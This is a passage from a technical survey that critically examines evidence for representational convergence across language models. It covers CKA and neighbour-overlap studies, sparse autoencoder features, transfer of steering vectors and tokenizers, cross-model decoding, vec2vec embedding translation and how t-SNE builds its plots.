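Capability accounted for 74 percent of the variance in CKA before calibration and 20 percent afterwards. A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on distances, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

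The loss of the CKA trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because calibrating the best of many layers can itself reverse a trend, as it did for the first Llama models. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, CKA's trend with model size kept its direction after calibration. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall shape converges.

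*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) also challenges the neighbour evidence. It found that the upward trend levels off for newer language models, and that neighbour overlap collapses on much larger sets of pictures if k stays fixed. It suggests that vision and language models agree only coarsely. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. But a fixed k tests a finer scale as the set grows. When Shi and colleagues raised k in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable, which accounts for at least part of the collapse but not the levelling off.

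You and colleagues questioned the restriction to neighbours. They compared minimum spanning trees, which link all items into one network with the shortest possible total length. In the earlier example of four tokens, the tree for model A links "cat" to "dog", "three" to "four", and one animal to one number. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You and colleagues therefore argued that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to the structure of the whole set.

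But a spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example, two of the three links are of this kind. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models share. This explains why You and colleagues saw a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. The remaining shared links are more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size, so the evidence for convergence at large scale is weak.

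You and colleagues also compared distances, using their stricter version of neighbour overlap, in which a smaller τ demands a closer match. The average score fell to 85.6 percent of its original value for τ = 1, 39.2 percent for τ = 0.1, and 5.8 percent for τ = 0.01. The score also increased less with model size as τ decreased.

All three percentages are close to what one would see if the gap between the logarithms of a shared neighbour's two scaled distances followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16. A typical shared neighbour would then be about 17 percent further away in one model than in the other. This estimate is rough because the scores are calibrated and come from the best layers, but it suggests that the sharp drop reflects a moderate mismatch and a very strict test. However, 17 percent could be a large mismatch if the distances vary little, as they often do in high-dimensional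 spaces.

All of these results compare a vision model with a language model, and the language models in the 204 pairs come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and original LLaMA families, which date from 2022 and 2023. Agreement is much easier for two language models given the same sentences than for one model given a caption and another given a picture, so two language models could agree on shape even if the mixed pairs do not. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) nevertheless cites Gröger and colleagues as a reason to prefer local scores for language models. The score it uses measures how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no relation.

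### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang compared 16 language models from eight families, including Llama and Qwen. They gave the models 800 problems and used ordinary linear CKA to compare the hidden states of the last input token. The problems came in equal numbers from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the numbers they report are averages over the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models, and 81 of those pairs contain models from different families.

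They divided each model's layers at a decision point, the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict from the hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. They also grouped the problems by how many of the 14 models solved them. The last column of the table gives the CKA expected between sets of unrelated random vectors with 3,072 coordinates, the width of Llama-3.2-3B. Real hidden states spread over fewer directions, so their chance level is lower.

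| Comparison | CKA | Problems | CKA of random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision point | 0.875 | 800 | 0.79 |
| After the decision point | 0.274 | 800 | 0.79 |
| Problems that 0–4 models solved | 0.897 | 201 | 0.94 |
| Problems that 10–14 models solved | 0.830 | 224 | 0.93 |
| Problems that all 14 models solved | 0.912 | 5 | 0.998 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 800 | 0.79 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 800 | 0.79 |

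The score for the five problems that every model solved is worthless, because five unrelated random vectors would score higher. The other scores are harder to judge.

Chance cannot explain the score of 0.875 before the decision point. By the formula for shuffled CKA, the hidden states would need an effective dimension of about 700 to reach that score by chance, which is more than random numbers of this width have. After the decision point, the score of 0.274 implies an effective dimension of at most about 220, since matched items rarely score below chance. The drop of 0.6 is too large to be explained entirely by a change in effective dimension, though such a change could contribute.

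The four benchmarks offer a simpler explanation for a high CKA score. Suppose that the benchmark a problem comes from accounts for a quarter of the variance in each model, and that the four benchmarks are equally far apart in both. Suppose also that the remaining variance is unrelated between the models and spread evenly over 200 directions. The shared part contributes (1/4)²/3, or 0.0208, to both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. The rest adds (3/4)²/200, or 0.0028, to the denominator only. The score is then 0.0208/0.0236, or 0.88, although the models share only the grouping of problems into mathematics, science, and so on. Debiasing wouldn't correct for this, but a baseline that shuffles problems only within each benchmark would.

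The paper's results by depth are also hard to reconcile. It reports an average CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep layers, but 0.274 for everything after the decision point. The claim that models represent the input similarly and diverge when they produce an answer may be right, but these figures are not strong evidence for it.

Usama and Chang claim that models are more alike on problems they fail. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the words of a hard problem, which leaves less room for models to differ. The hard and easy groups differ slightly in size, but in the simplified setting with evenly spread variance this could produce a gap of at most 0.03, less than half of the observed 0.067. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). In four models without instruction tuning, the hard group was larger than the easy one (173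 problems against 100), which should have lowered its CKA, but its CKA was still higher (0.962 against 0.827).

Sample size therefore doesn't explain the overall gap, but much of it could arise because the hard and easy groups contain different proportions of each benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 for mathematics, an average of only 0.02.

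CKA was 0.864 between networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592 against 0.435). Chance would give an overlap of about 0.01 or less, so differences in effective dimension cannot explain the result. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes models less similar.

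The agreement may come more from the texts than from the architecture, since untrained networks can agree merely because the texts share words. Training replaces some of this information about wording with information about meaning and the likely next token, on which models may agree less exactly. A score of 0.612 is compatible with models that learned much in common, but it can't show that they did, because wording alone can produce a higher score. Testing the models on texts that mean the same thing in different words could separate the effect of shared wording from that of shared learning.

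### Ordinary passages and averaged words

A small independent test used debiased CKA on 10,000 ordinary passages and found much less agreement. It compared six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at nine depths each, and took the highest of the 81 scores for each pair of models.

| Models | Highest debiased CKA | Average over layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.21 | 0.05 |
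| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The agreement across families is weak but real, since none of 500 shuffles reached the observed scores. The contrast with the two Llama models probably overstates the effect of family, because both descend from the same 8B model and their highest score came from the first layer, where a shared tokenizer helps most. The test also did not compare Llama with Qwen.

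A larger study points to much closer agreement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, whose comparison of output tables gave 0.64, also compared hidden states. For each of its 1,456 words, it collected text snippets ending in that word and averaged the last token's hidden states. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the debiased CKA was 0.76. Clipping the most extreme 5 percent of values raised it to 0.88, so outliers had obscured some of the agreement. Outliers may have affected the small test in the same way.

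Averaging over snippets probably explains more of the difference. Suppose a hidden state consists of two equally large parts, one that depends on the word and is identical in two models, and one that depends on the context and is uncorrelated between them. For single snippets, matching coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, and the CKA is 0.25. Averaging ten snippets per word divides the variance of the context part by ten, which raises the correlation to 0.91 and the CKA to 0.83 with no change in either model. In real models the context parts are surely somewhat correlated, but the example shows that 0.2 and 0.76 need not conflict, since the lower figure describes how models arrange whole passages and the higher one how they arrange words in use.

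Similarity may also depend on the kind of model. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, with three models that process text only from left to right, as Llama and Qwen do. CKA was consistently higher among the three than between any of them and FLAN-T5. Neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups, so the difference may lie in the overall shape rather than in which texts are neighbours.

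The safest way to compare Llama and Qwen on whole texts would be to combine the methods these studies used separately. The comparison would use passages of similar length from one kind of source, report debiased CKA with and without clipping, and run untrained copies of both models on the same passages. A few hundred pairs of paraphrases would help show whether the models agree on meaning or only on wording.

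### Features from sparse autoencoders

Hidden states mix many kinds of information, so two models could share the same building blocks but combine them in different proportions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the blocks. It is a small network, trained on one layer of a language model, that turns each hidden state x into a long list of numbers h and then rebuilds x from it:

h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h

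Training penalises non-zero entries in h, so only a few are active at a time. Each entry is called a feature and ideally responds to one concept, such as a country or an emotion. The matching column of W′ is the feature's direction in the space of hidden states.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether two models arrange these directions in the same way. They ran both models on the same text and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most closely. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs that shared none of their most strongly activating tokens, and features that matched more than one partner. They compared the directions of the remaining pairs using SVCCA and RSA, with random pairings as the baseline.

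Middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, though still far above its baseline of 0.0004. Since SVCCA ignores stretching and RSA does not, the two sets of features seem to match much more closely after a linear map than they do in their original shapes.

Lan and colleagues also ran a stricter test, shuffling features within one group of concepts. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B.

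| Concepts | Pythia, paired | Pythia, shuffled | Gemma, paired | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

All the scores were clearly higher than the shuffled scores, except the one for countries in Gemma (p = 0.07). The models therefore arrange features similarly within these groups, beyond roughly sorting them into the same topics. Few of the other studies tested for similarity within groups.

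However, the result covers only part of each model. The filters usually kept about 20 percent of the feature pairs, but only 7 percent for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose SVCCA score was 0.3. Lan and colleagues also cite work from 2025 showing that different sparse autoencoders each learn many features that the others lack, so an unmatched feature may reflect the autoencoder rather than the language model.

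The pairing relies on shared tokens, so every comparison was between models with the same tokenizer, and none was between Llama and Qwen. Correlating activity only at positions where both tokenizers produce the same token could extend the method to models with different tokenizers. Such positions are common in ordinary text. The evidence across model families is so far mostly anecdotal. For example, Lan and colleagues mention earlier findings that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

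*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* avoids the pairing problem by defining directions through words. For each word, it finds the direction in a layer's hidden states that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the same position or later. This allows a word-by-word comparison of two models without autoencoders or matching tokenizers. The debiased CKA between model families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

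Two controls make this result more convincing than a high score alone. When the researchers replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept each model's trained output table, the score was 0.57. Training therefore makes models more alike here, the opposite of what Usama and Chang found with last-token states. When the researchers removed what could be predicted from word co-occurrence and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the score fell only to 0.72.

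The same data can be used to test convergence with size among language models alone. Agreement rose with the number of parameters up to about 1 billion and then levelled off. The Gemma 3 models still agreed somewhat less with the rest, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71. If this plateau holds more widely, choosing larger versions of Llama and Qwen would not make their geometries match much better.

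## Testing a match by carrying information from one model to another

A more direct way to compare two models is to test whether something from one still works in the other. Researchers fit a map from model A's vectors to model B's using some paired items, then test it on pairs they left out. Mikolov and colleagues did this with English and Spanish word vectors in 2013. With language models, researchers have transferred token vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour, and hidden states that the second model then processes.

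The results are often easier to interpret than a CKA score because they come in familiar units, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. But they also depend on how flexible the map is and how demanding the task is, so a good result can be weaker evidence of a match than it seems.

### Three kinds of map

Suppose the rows of X and Y are the two models' vectors for the same items. Least squares chooses the matrix W that makes ‖XW − Y‖² as small as possible:

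W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

An affine map also adds a constant vector, which corrects for a shift between the two spaces. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries in W:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The penalty mostly shrinks the weights for weak directions. If the squared coordinates of X along one of its principal directions add up to s, ridge multiplies the least-squares weights for that direction by s/(s + λ). With λ = 10, a direction with s = 1,000 keeps 99 percent of its weight and one with s = 1 keeps 9 percent. This helps when the weak directions are mostly noise, which plain least squares can amplify.

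The third kind is the rotation from Procrustes alignment, which can't change any distance. If a rotation works on held-out items, that supports the claim that the two sets have the same shape. If only least squares works, that supports the weaker claim that a linear map carries one set onto the other. In the earlier example of four tokens, least squares carries model C onto model A perfectly by multiplying the horizontal coordinates by eight, which no rotation can do.

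Held-out items are essential because a flexible map can fit even unrelated data. With n items and d coordinates in the source, least squares explains about d/n of the variance in its own fitting data even if the two sets are unrelated. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear maps between the layers of two models with 4,096 coordinates each. On the 22,400 token positions used for fitting, the maps explained 62 to 94 percent of the variance for nearly every pair of layers, including layers at very different depths. Unrelated data would have given about 18 percent. On held-out text, maps between corresponding layers explained 49 percent in one direction and 54 percent in the other. Overfitting may not explain the whole gap, since the two tests also scaled the vectors differently.

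For token tables, randomly splitting items into fitting and test sets makes the test too easy. "House", "house" and " house" have similar vectors, so fitting a map on two of them is almost like fitting it on the third as well. All spellings of a word should go in the same set.

Using a neural network as the map weakens the test further, because the network can do part of the task itself. The shuffled and untrained baselines described earlier are useful for any kind of map.

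### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that makes some behaviour more likely when one adds it to a model's hidden states. Lee and colleagues tested whether a steering vector from one model also works in another. They fitted a least-squares map A from the source model's output table to the target's, using 100,000 randomly chosen tokens, and then added the mapped vector at one layer of the target:

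hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ) + αAv

Here v is the source model's steering vector and α sets its strength. (GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so its sample must have been smaller.)

A map fitted on output tables can plausibly carry directions between the models' hidden states, because adding a token's row of the table to the last hidden state raises that token's score. A vector added at an earlier layer can partly remain in the last hidden state, since later layers only add to the hidden state.

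For Llama 3, the test covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. Each question had two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour, and Lee and colleagues measured how the probability of that answer changed with α. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B models affected the 8B model much as its own vectors did. In GPT-2, subtracting a transferred toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own vector.

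The tokens nearest to a vector give a rough idea of its content. In Llama 3 8B, the reverse of the vector for immediate rewards lies near "wait", "waits" and "waiting". After it is mapped into the 3B model, it lies near "Wait" and "waiting", but also near "two" and "three". The mapping preserves some of the meaning but adds some noise.

This is good evidence that the map carries useful information, but weak evidence that models converge independently. Lee and colleagues describe no control with a random direction, and they transferred only between models in the same family. The 1B and 3B Llama models were also derived from the 8B model. The method doesn't require a shared tokenizer, though, so it could be used across families. Llama and Qwen share about 110,000 tokens, which is enough to fit the same kind of map.

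### Transplanting a tokenizer

Goddard and Fernandes Neto did carry token vectors between families. They wanted to give a model (the base) the tokenizer of another (the donor) without any further training. Tokens that both models have keep their vectors from the base. Each of the donor's other tokens needs a new vector, which a method called orthogonal matching pursuit supplies in five steps:

1. In the donor's token table, find the shared token whose vector has the largest dot product, positive or negative, with the vector of the missing token.
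2. Approximate the missing token's vector by a multiple of that shared token's vector, using least squares, and subtract the approximation.
3. Find the shared token that best matches what is left over, and refit the weights of all the tokens chosen so far.
4. Repeat until k tokens are in use. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend 64.
5. Add up the base model's vectors for the same k tokens, using the same weights.

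With k = 8, for example, Qwen 2.5's vector for the Chinese word for "expert" is approximately 0.166 times the vector for "experts", plus 0.163 times that for "expert", plus 0.125 times that for "Scientists", plus weighted vectors for other words, including the Chinese words for "teacher" and "director".

Goddard and Fernandes Neto justify the last step by assuming that a rotation roughly connects the two tables. The step would work with any linear map, because a linear map sends a weighted sum of vectors to the same weighted sum of their images. The method therefore tests whether a linear map roughly connects the tables, not whether they have the same shape.

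The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last two columns show baselines that give every missing token either the average vector from the base model's embedding table or a vector of zeros.

| Base model and new tokenizer | Test | Original | Matching pursuit | Average vector | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3's | MMLU | 64.5% | 62.2% | 59.4% | 58.5% |
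| Mistral NeMo 12B, Llama 3's | GSM8K | 55.9% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo's | MMLU | 72.0% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo's | GSM8K | 82.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3 1B, Qwen 2.5's | MMLU | 36.7% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3 1B, Qwen 2.5's | GSM8K | 6.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The first row is the best evidence for a shared geometry. Llama 3 and Mistral NeMo come from different companies and share only about 71,000 tokens, so many tokens needed new vectors. Matching pursuit scored 3.7 points higher than using zeros, well beyond the sampling error of about 0.4 points, and recovered about 60 percent of the loss from using zeros. But k = 8 already gave 61.3 percent, so most of the gain may require only that a token is closely related to similar tokens in both tables, not that a single linear map connects the tables.

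The run with Llama and Qwen provides almost no evidence about geometry, because using zeros for the new vectors worked just as well. The two vocabularies share nearly all the English tokens that the tests use, so the new vectors hardly mattered. A comparison with published methods alone would have made the run's 36.4 percent on MMLU look like a success, because four of those methods, used without their usual further training, scored between 23 and 27 percent.

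The maths scores need a different explanation. Goddard and Fernandes Neto blame the mismatch in number tokens. This may partly explain the scores when Mistral NeMo receives Llama's tokenizer, because matching pursuit has to approximate the multi-digit numbers. But Llama already has all of Qwen's number tokens, so a mismatch can't explain why it fails with Qwen's tokenizer. It probably fails because it now receives 450 as three tokens instead of one. When both tokenizers split numbers into digits, as Qwen's and Mistral NeMo's do, most of the maths ability survives with any of the three kinds of vector.

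*Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) puts the method to practical use in its recipe for adapting existing models to Portuguese. The recipe includes further training after the transplant, which can repair poor vectors, so the quality of the final model does not show whether the embedding geometries matched.

### Reading Qwen's hidden states with Llama's output table

Gorbett and Jana ran Qwen on a text, mapped its last-layer hidden state into Llama's space, and used Llama's output table to choose the next token. They fitted the affine map by ridge regression on 4,000 examples, without training either model. They paired the hidden state at each Llama token with the one at the first Qwen token that ended at the same character or later. Llama's single token for 450, for instance, would be paired with Qwen's hidden state at the final 0, where Qwen has processed the whole number.

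They then tested the combinations on 100 MMLU questions:

| Hidden states from | Output table from | Source alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 1B | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 270M | 58% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 28% |
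| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 36% |

Gorbett and Jana emphasise that transfer works better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Much of this asymmetry arises because the source model works out the answer, so the combination can hardly do better than the source. Transfer from Qwen to Llama keeps 97 percent of the source's own score, and transfer from Llama to Qwen keeps 83 percent. Even that difference is uncertain, because the sampling error with 100 questions is about 5 points, and a second experiment on the same two models gave scores of 70 and 58 percent, with no loss in either direction.

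The exam is also a weak test of the map, because the map only has to preserve the relative scores of the letters A, B, C and D, which three numbers per question can describe. A combined score of 68 percent therefore doesn't show that thousands of dimensions match.

Writing free text is a harder test, because the map has to work for the whole vocabulary and errors can build up from one token to the next. Two other language models rated answers to everyday instructions from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3 8B's output table scored 4.5 and the reverse combination 3.9, compared with 7.1 for Llama 3 8B alone. Many answers were coherent, but some got stuck repeating themselves. For example, when Llama 3 8B used a larger Qwen model's output table, its answer about dogs' sense of smell ended by repeating "highly specialized". The linear map between the two families therefore preserves much, but not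 all, of the information the output table uses.

Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text correlated strongly (0.90) with how often the two tokenizers split the same text the same way. Llama's and Qwen's tokenizers match on 92.5 percent of tokens. Gemma's matches those of the other families on less than 24 percent, and every combination with Gemma failed. These failures don't show that Gemma has a different geometry, because a last hidden state mainly encodes the next token. If one model is about to write "450" and the other "4", their states should differ even if the models represent the number similarly.

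Tokenizer agreement does not fully explain the scores either. Mistral NeMo scored 4.1 with the output table of Qwen2.5-14B, while the reverse combination scored 1.9, although tokenizer agreement is the same in both directions. Small source models also failed when the tokenizers were identical. For example, Llama 3.2 1B scored only 1.8 with the output table of Llama 3 8B.

### Is there a match before the last layer?

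Gorbett and Jana repeated the exam with hidden states from earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B, which has 32.

| Depth | Qwen to Llama | Llama to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 0% | 0% |
| About half | 0% | 0% |
| About three quarters | 0% | 0% |
| One layer before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last layer | 70% | 58% |

They conclude that the two models match only in the last one or two layers. This seems to conflict with studies that found high CKA between model families well before the final layers. But the experiment appears to send the mapped middle state straight to the target's output table, skipping the target layers in between. Llama's own state from layer 16 might also produce nonsense if decoded this way. Scores of 0 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, mean that the combination produced no valid answers, as one would expect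 if the output table can't decode the states. A control that applies Llama's output table to Llama's own middle layers would show how much the zeros have to do with Qwen.

The paper also reports that the map fitted the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. This probably describes the numerical accuracy of the solver rather than a perfect match between the middle layers, because a linear map with a few thousand inputs could hardly fit 1.55 million pairs of real hidden states exactly. The paper's loss curves for another pair of models also stay far above zero.

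A fairer test of the middle layers, called model stitching, would pass the mapped state through the rest of the target model. Kotama and colleagues describe earlier work that stitched language models of one series with a single affine map. They tried stitching two models with very different designs. Pythia is a transformer, like Llama and Qwen, while RWKV is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token. The two were otherwise well matched, because they share a tokenizer, have 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, and learned from the same main collection of text. Kotama and colleagues used a small neural network to convert the hidden states between them.

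When the first 5 layers of Pythia fed the remaining 27 layers of RWKV through the converter, accuracy on multiple-choice science questions did not differ significantly from RWKV's alone. No combination matched Pythia, the stronger of the two models, and all became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which was unlike the instructions used to train the converter. On held-out text similar to its training data, the converter explained 56 to 59 percent of the variance in the other model's hidden states. With shuffled pairs, it always did worse than predicting the average. Some structure in earlier layers therefore carries over, at least between these two models.

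The same study found an average CKA of only 0.05 between corresponding layers, although an affine map could predict about half of the held-out variance. There are two likely reasons. Stretching lowers CKA, but an affine map can undo it. Kotama and colleagues also computed CKA on raw hidden states, including outliers, but fitted the maps after scaling every coordinate to the same variance. High CKA in the middle layers is therefore compatible with failed transfer, and low CKA with successful transfer.

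The small independent test that found a debiased CKA of about 0.2 between families gave a weaker result. It also transferred probes, which are simple classifiers trained on one model's hidden states. The author fitted a linear map on 10,000 ordinary passages, used it to carry one model's hidden states into another, and applied the second model's probe. Between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the transferred probes recognised sports news 71 percent of the time and toxic text 64 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. They were close to guessing on whether a film review was positive. Between two Llama models, the sports probe reached 97 percent, almost as good as a probe trained directly on the second model.

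The models may share more than the cross-family figures indicate. A map fitted on the news texts did worse on sports (50 percent) than the map fitted on general text, which suggests that poor fitting, and not only a difference between the models, lowered the scores. The models were also smaller than Gorbett and Jana's, and the map was fitted on less than a hundredth as many pairs as theirs.

### Text embeddings with paired examples

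Classifiers often take text embeddings as input. Gorbett and Jana trained a classifier on one company's embeddings, then applied an affine map to another company's embeddings and gave it the results. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on Google's Gemini embeddings when given mapped OpenAI embeddings.

| Task | Gemini's own embeddings | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on other texts |
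|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news stories | 92.6% | 91.6% | 85.9% |
| Types of Wikipedia entry | 98.9% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Types of question | 95.4% | 94.0% | 57.6% |

The other texts were general Wikipedia passages and film reviews. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models' embeddings is largely independent of the task. The accuracies in the last column are well above guessing, so part of the relation is general. But the losses of about 40 points show that a map can work almost perfectly near the texts used to fit it and poorly elsewhere. If a single linear relation held across the whole space, and the map were fitted on enough varied text, accuracy would not fall so much.

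### Text embeddings without paired examples

All the maps so far needed pairs of matching points. But if two clouds of points have the same distinctive shape, it should be possible to line them up without knowing which points match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using a method called vec2vec. They were interested partly in security, because someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them into a familiar model's space and recover information about the texts.

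Vec2vec learns from two collections of embeddings, one from each model, of entirely different texts. Small networks translate each model's vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. Training has four aims:

- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
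- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

Each collection had a million short passages. Jha and colleagues tested the translation by applying it to the embedding of a new text and checking whether the nearest of the other model's embeddings belonged to the same text. Their main experiments used five embedding models, three of which start from the same pretrained network, BERT. Pairs among those three are not evidence that models converge independently, because 99 to 100 percent of the texts matched even without translation. Zhang and Goldstein found that language models with common initial weights tend to keep the same axes. The first three rows below therefore include only pairs that start from different networks. The last two rows involve CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

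| Test | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Translating into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Translating out of CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is impressive, since guessing would be right about 0.01 percent of the time and the method had no matched pairs to learn from. The similarities within each space were evidently enough to identify the texts. The medical records show the method's limits. Untranslated vectors matched 98 percent of them between GTE and E5, two of the BERT-based models, so the records are distinct enough to tell apart. Vec2vec lowered that to 54 percent from GTE to E5 and 60 percent from E5 to GTE. The learned translation depends on the kind of text it was trained on, much like the affine maps between Gemini and OpenAI.

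The only test with a current large model paired a Qwen3 embedding model with GTE. After 20 days of training on one GPU, vec2vec picked the right text out of 1,024 92 percent of the time in one direction and 88 percent in the other.

Training is also unreliable. For two models that start from different networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 percent accuracy within a fixed training time. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results, but someone without any pairs would need another way to recognise a good run.

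Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticised the cost and instability of the method and showed that something much simpler works. It assumes that the map is close to a rotation:

1. Centre each collection and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Sort each collection into 20 clusters, and compute the cosine similarities between the clusters' centres.
3. Pair the clusters of the two models so that the two tables of similarities agree as well as possible. Repeat the clustering and pairing 30 times, since any one attempt may go wrong.
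4. Describe every text by its similarities to the paired centres. Provisionally match each text in one collection with the average of the 50 texts in the other whose descriptions are most similar.
5. Find the best rotation for these provisional pairs.
6. Apply the rotation, match each text with its new nearest neighbours, fit again, and repeat. Each round averages the old map with the new one, so the result is only approximately a rotation.

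With the same five embedding models, the correct text ranked first in 96 to 100 percent of cases for every pair. Dar used 60,000 sentences in total, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then runs occasionally ended near 90 percent.

These results are the strongest evidence that separately developed text encoders share more than a linear relation, because a near-rotation can hardly stretch or squeeze the space. But they don't show that the shapes are the same. After the final step, the average cosine similarity between a mapped vector and its true partner was only 0.49 to 0.71. For vectors of length 1, this average nearly equals the rescaled Procrustes similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The correct text can still come first because the wrong texts are much further away. If the vectors were spread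 evenly over 768 dimensions, the best of 8,191 wrong candidates would have a cosine of about 0.14.

Vec2vec's cosine similarities look better, at 0.74 to 0.92, but Jha and colleagues measured them without centring the vectors. A model's embeddings all tend to point in a similar direction, so even wrong matches look close. For translations into GTE's space, vec2vec typically reached 0.87, while a baseline that identified almost none of the texts reached 0.85.

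The five encoders also differ more in design than in purpose. All five have to place texts with similar meanings close together, and all return 768 coordinates. The hidden states of Llama and Qwen are used to predict the next token, so a near-rotation may fit them less well.

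## How t-SNE makes a picture and what it discards

The tests so far all use the full vectors. A t-SNE plot gives each item only two numbers, so it loses most of what those tests measure. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton, who published the method in 2008, designed it to keep near neighbours together, even when this distorts large distances. The algorithm's details explain why its plots often show real groups but can also mislead.

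### From distances to probabilities

t-SNE first converts distances into probabilities. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the full space, the probability of drawing j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all items except i. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The algorithm adjusts it separately for each item until the perplexity reaches a value that the user has chosen:

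perplexity = exp(−Σⱼ p(j|i) log p(j|i))

A perplexity of 30 means the probabilities are as spread out as if 30 neighbours had equal shares. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested values from 5 to 50. Items in crowded regions get a small bandwidth and isolated items a large one, so the plot loses most information about each region's density.

For model A in the earlier four-token example, the squared distances from "cat" are 1 to "dog", 16 to "three" and 17 to "four". A perplexity of 2 requires a bandwidth of about 2, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.77, "three" 0.12 and "four" 0.11. "Three" and "four" together get almost a quarter of the total because "cat" has only one close neighbour and a perplexity of 2 sets the effective number of neighbours to two.

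The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that each pair has one value and all the values sum to 1:

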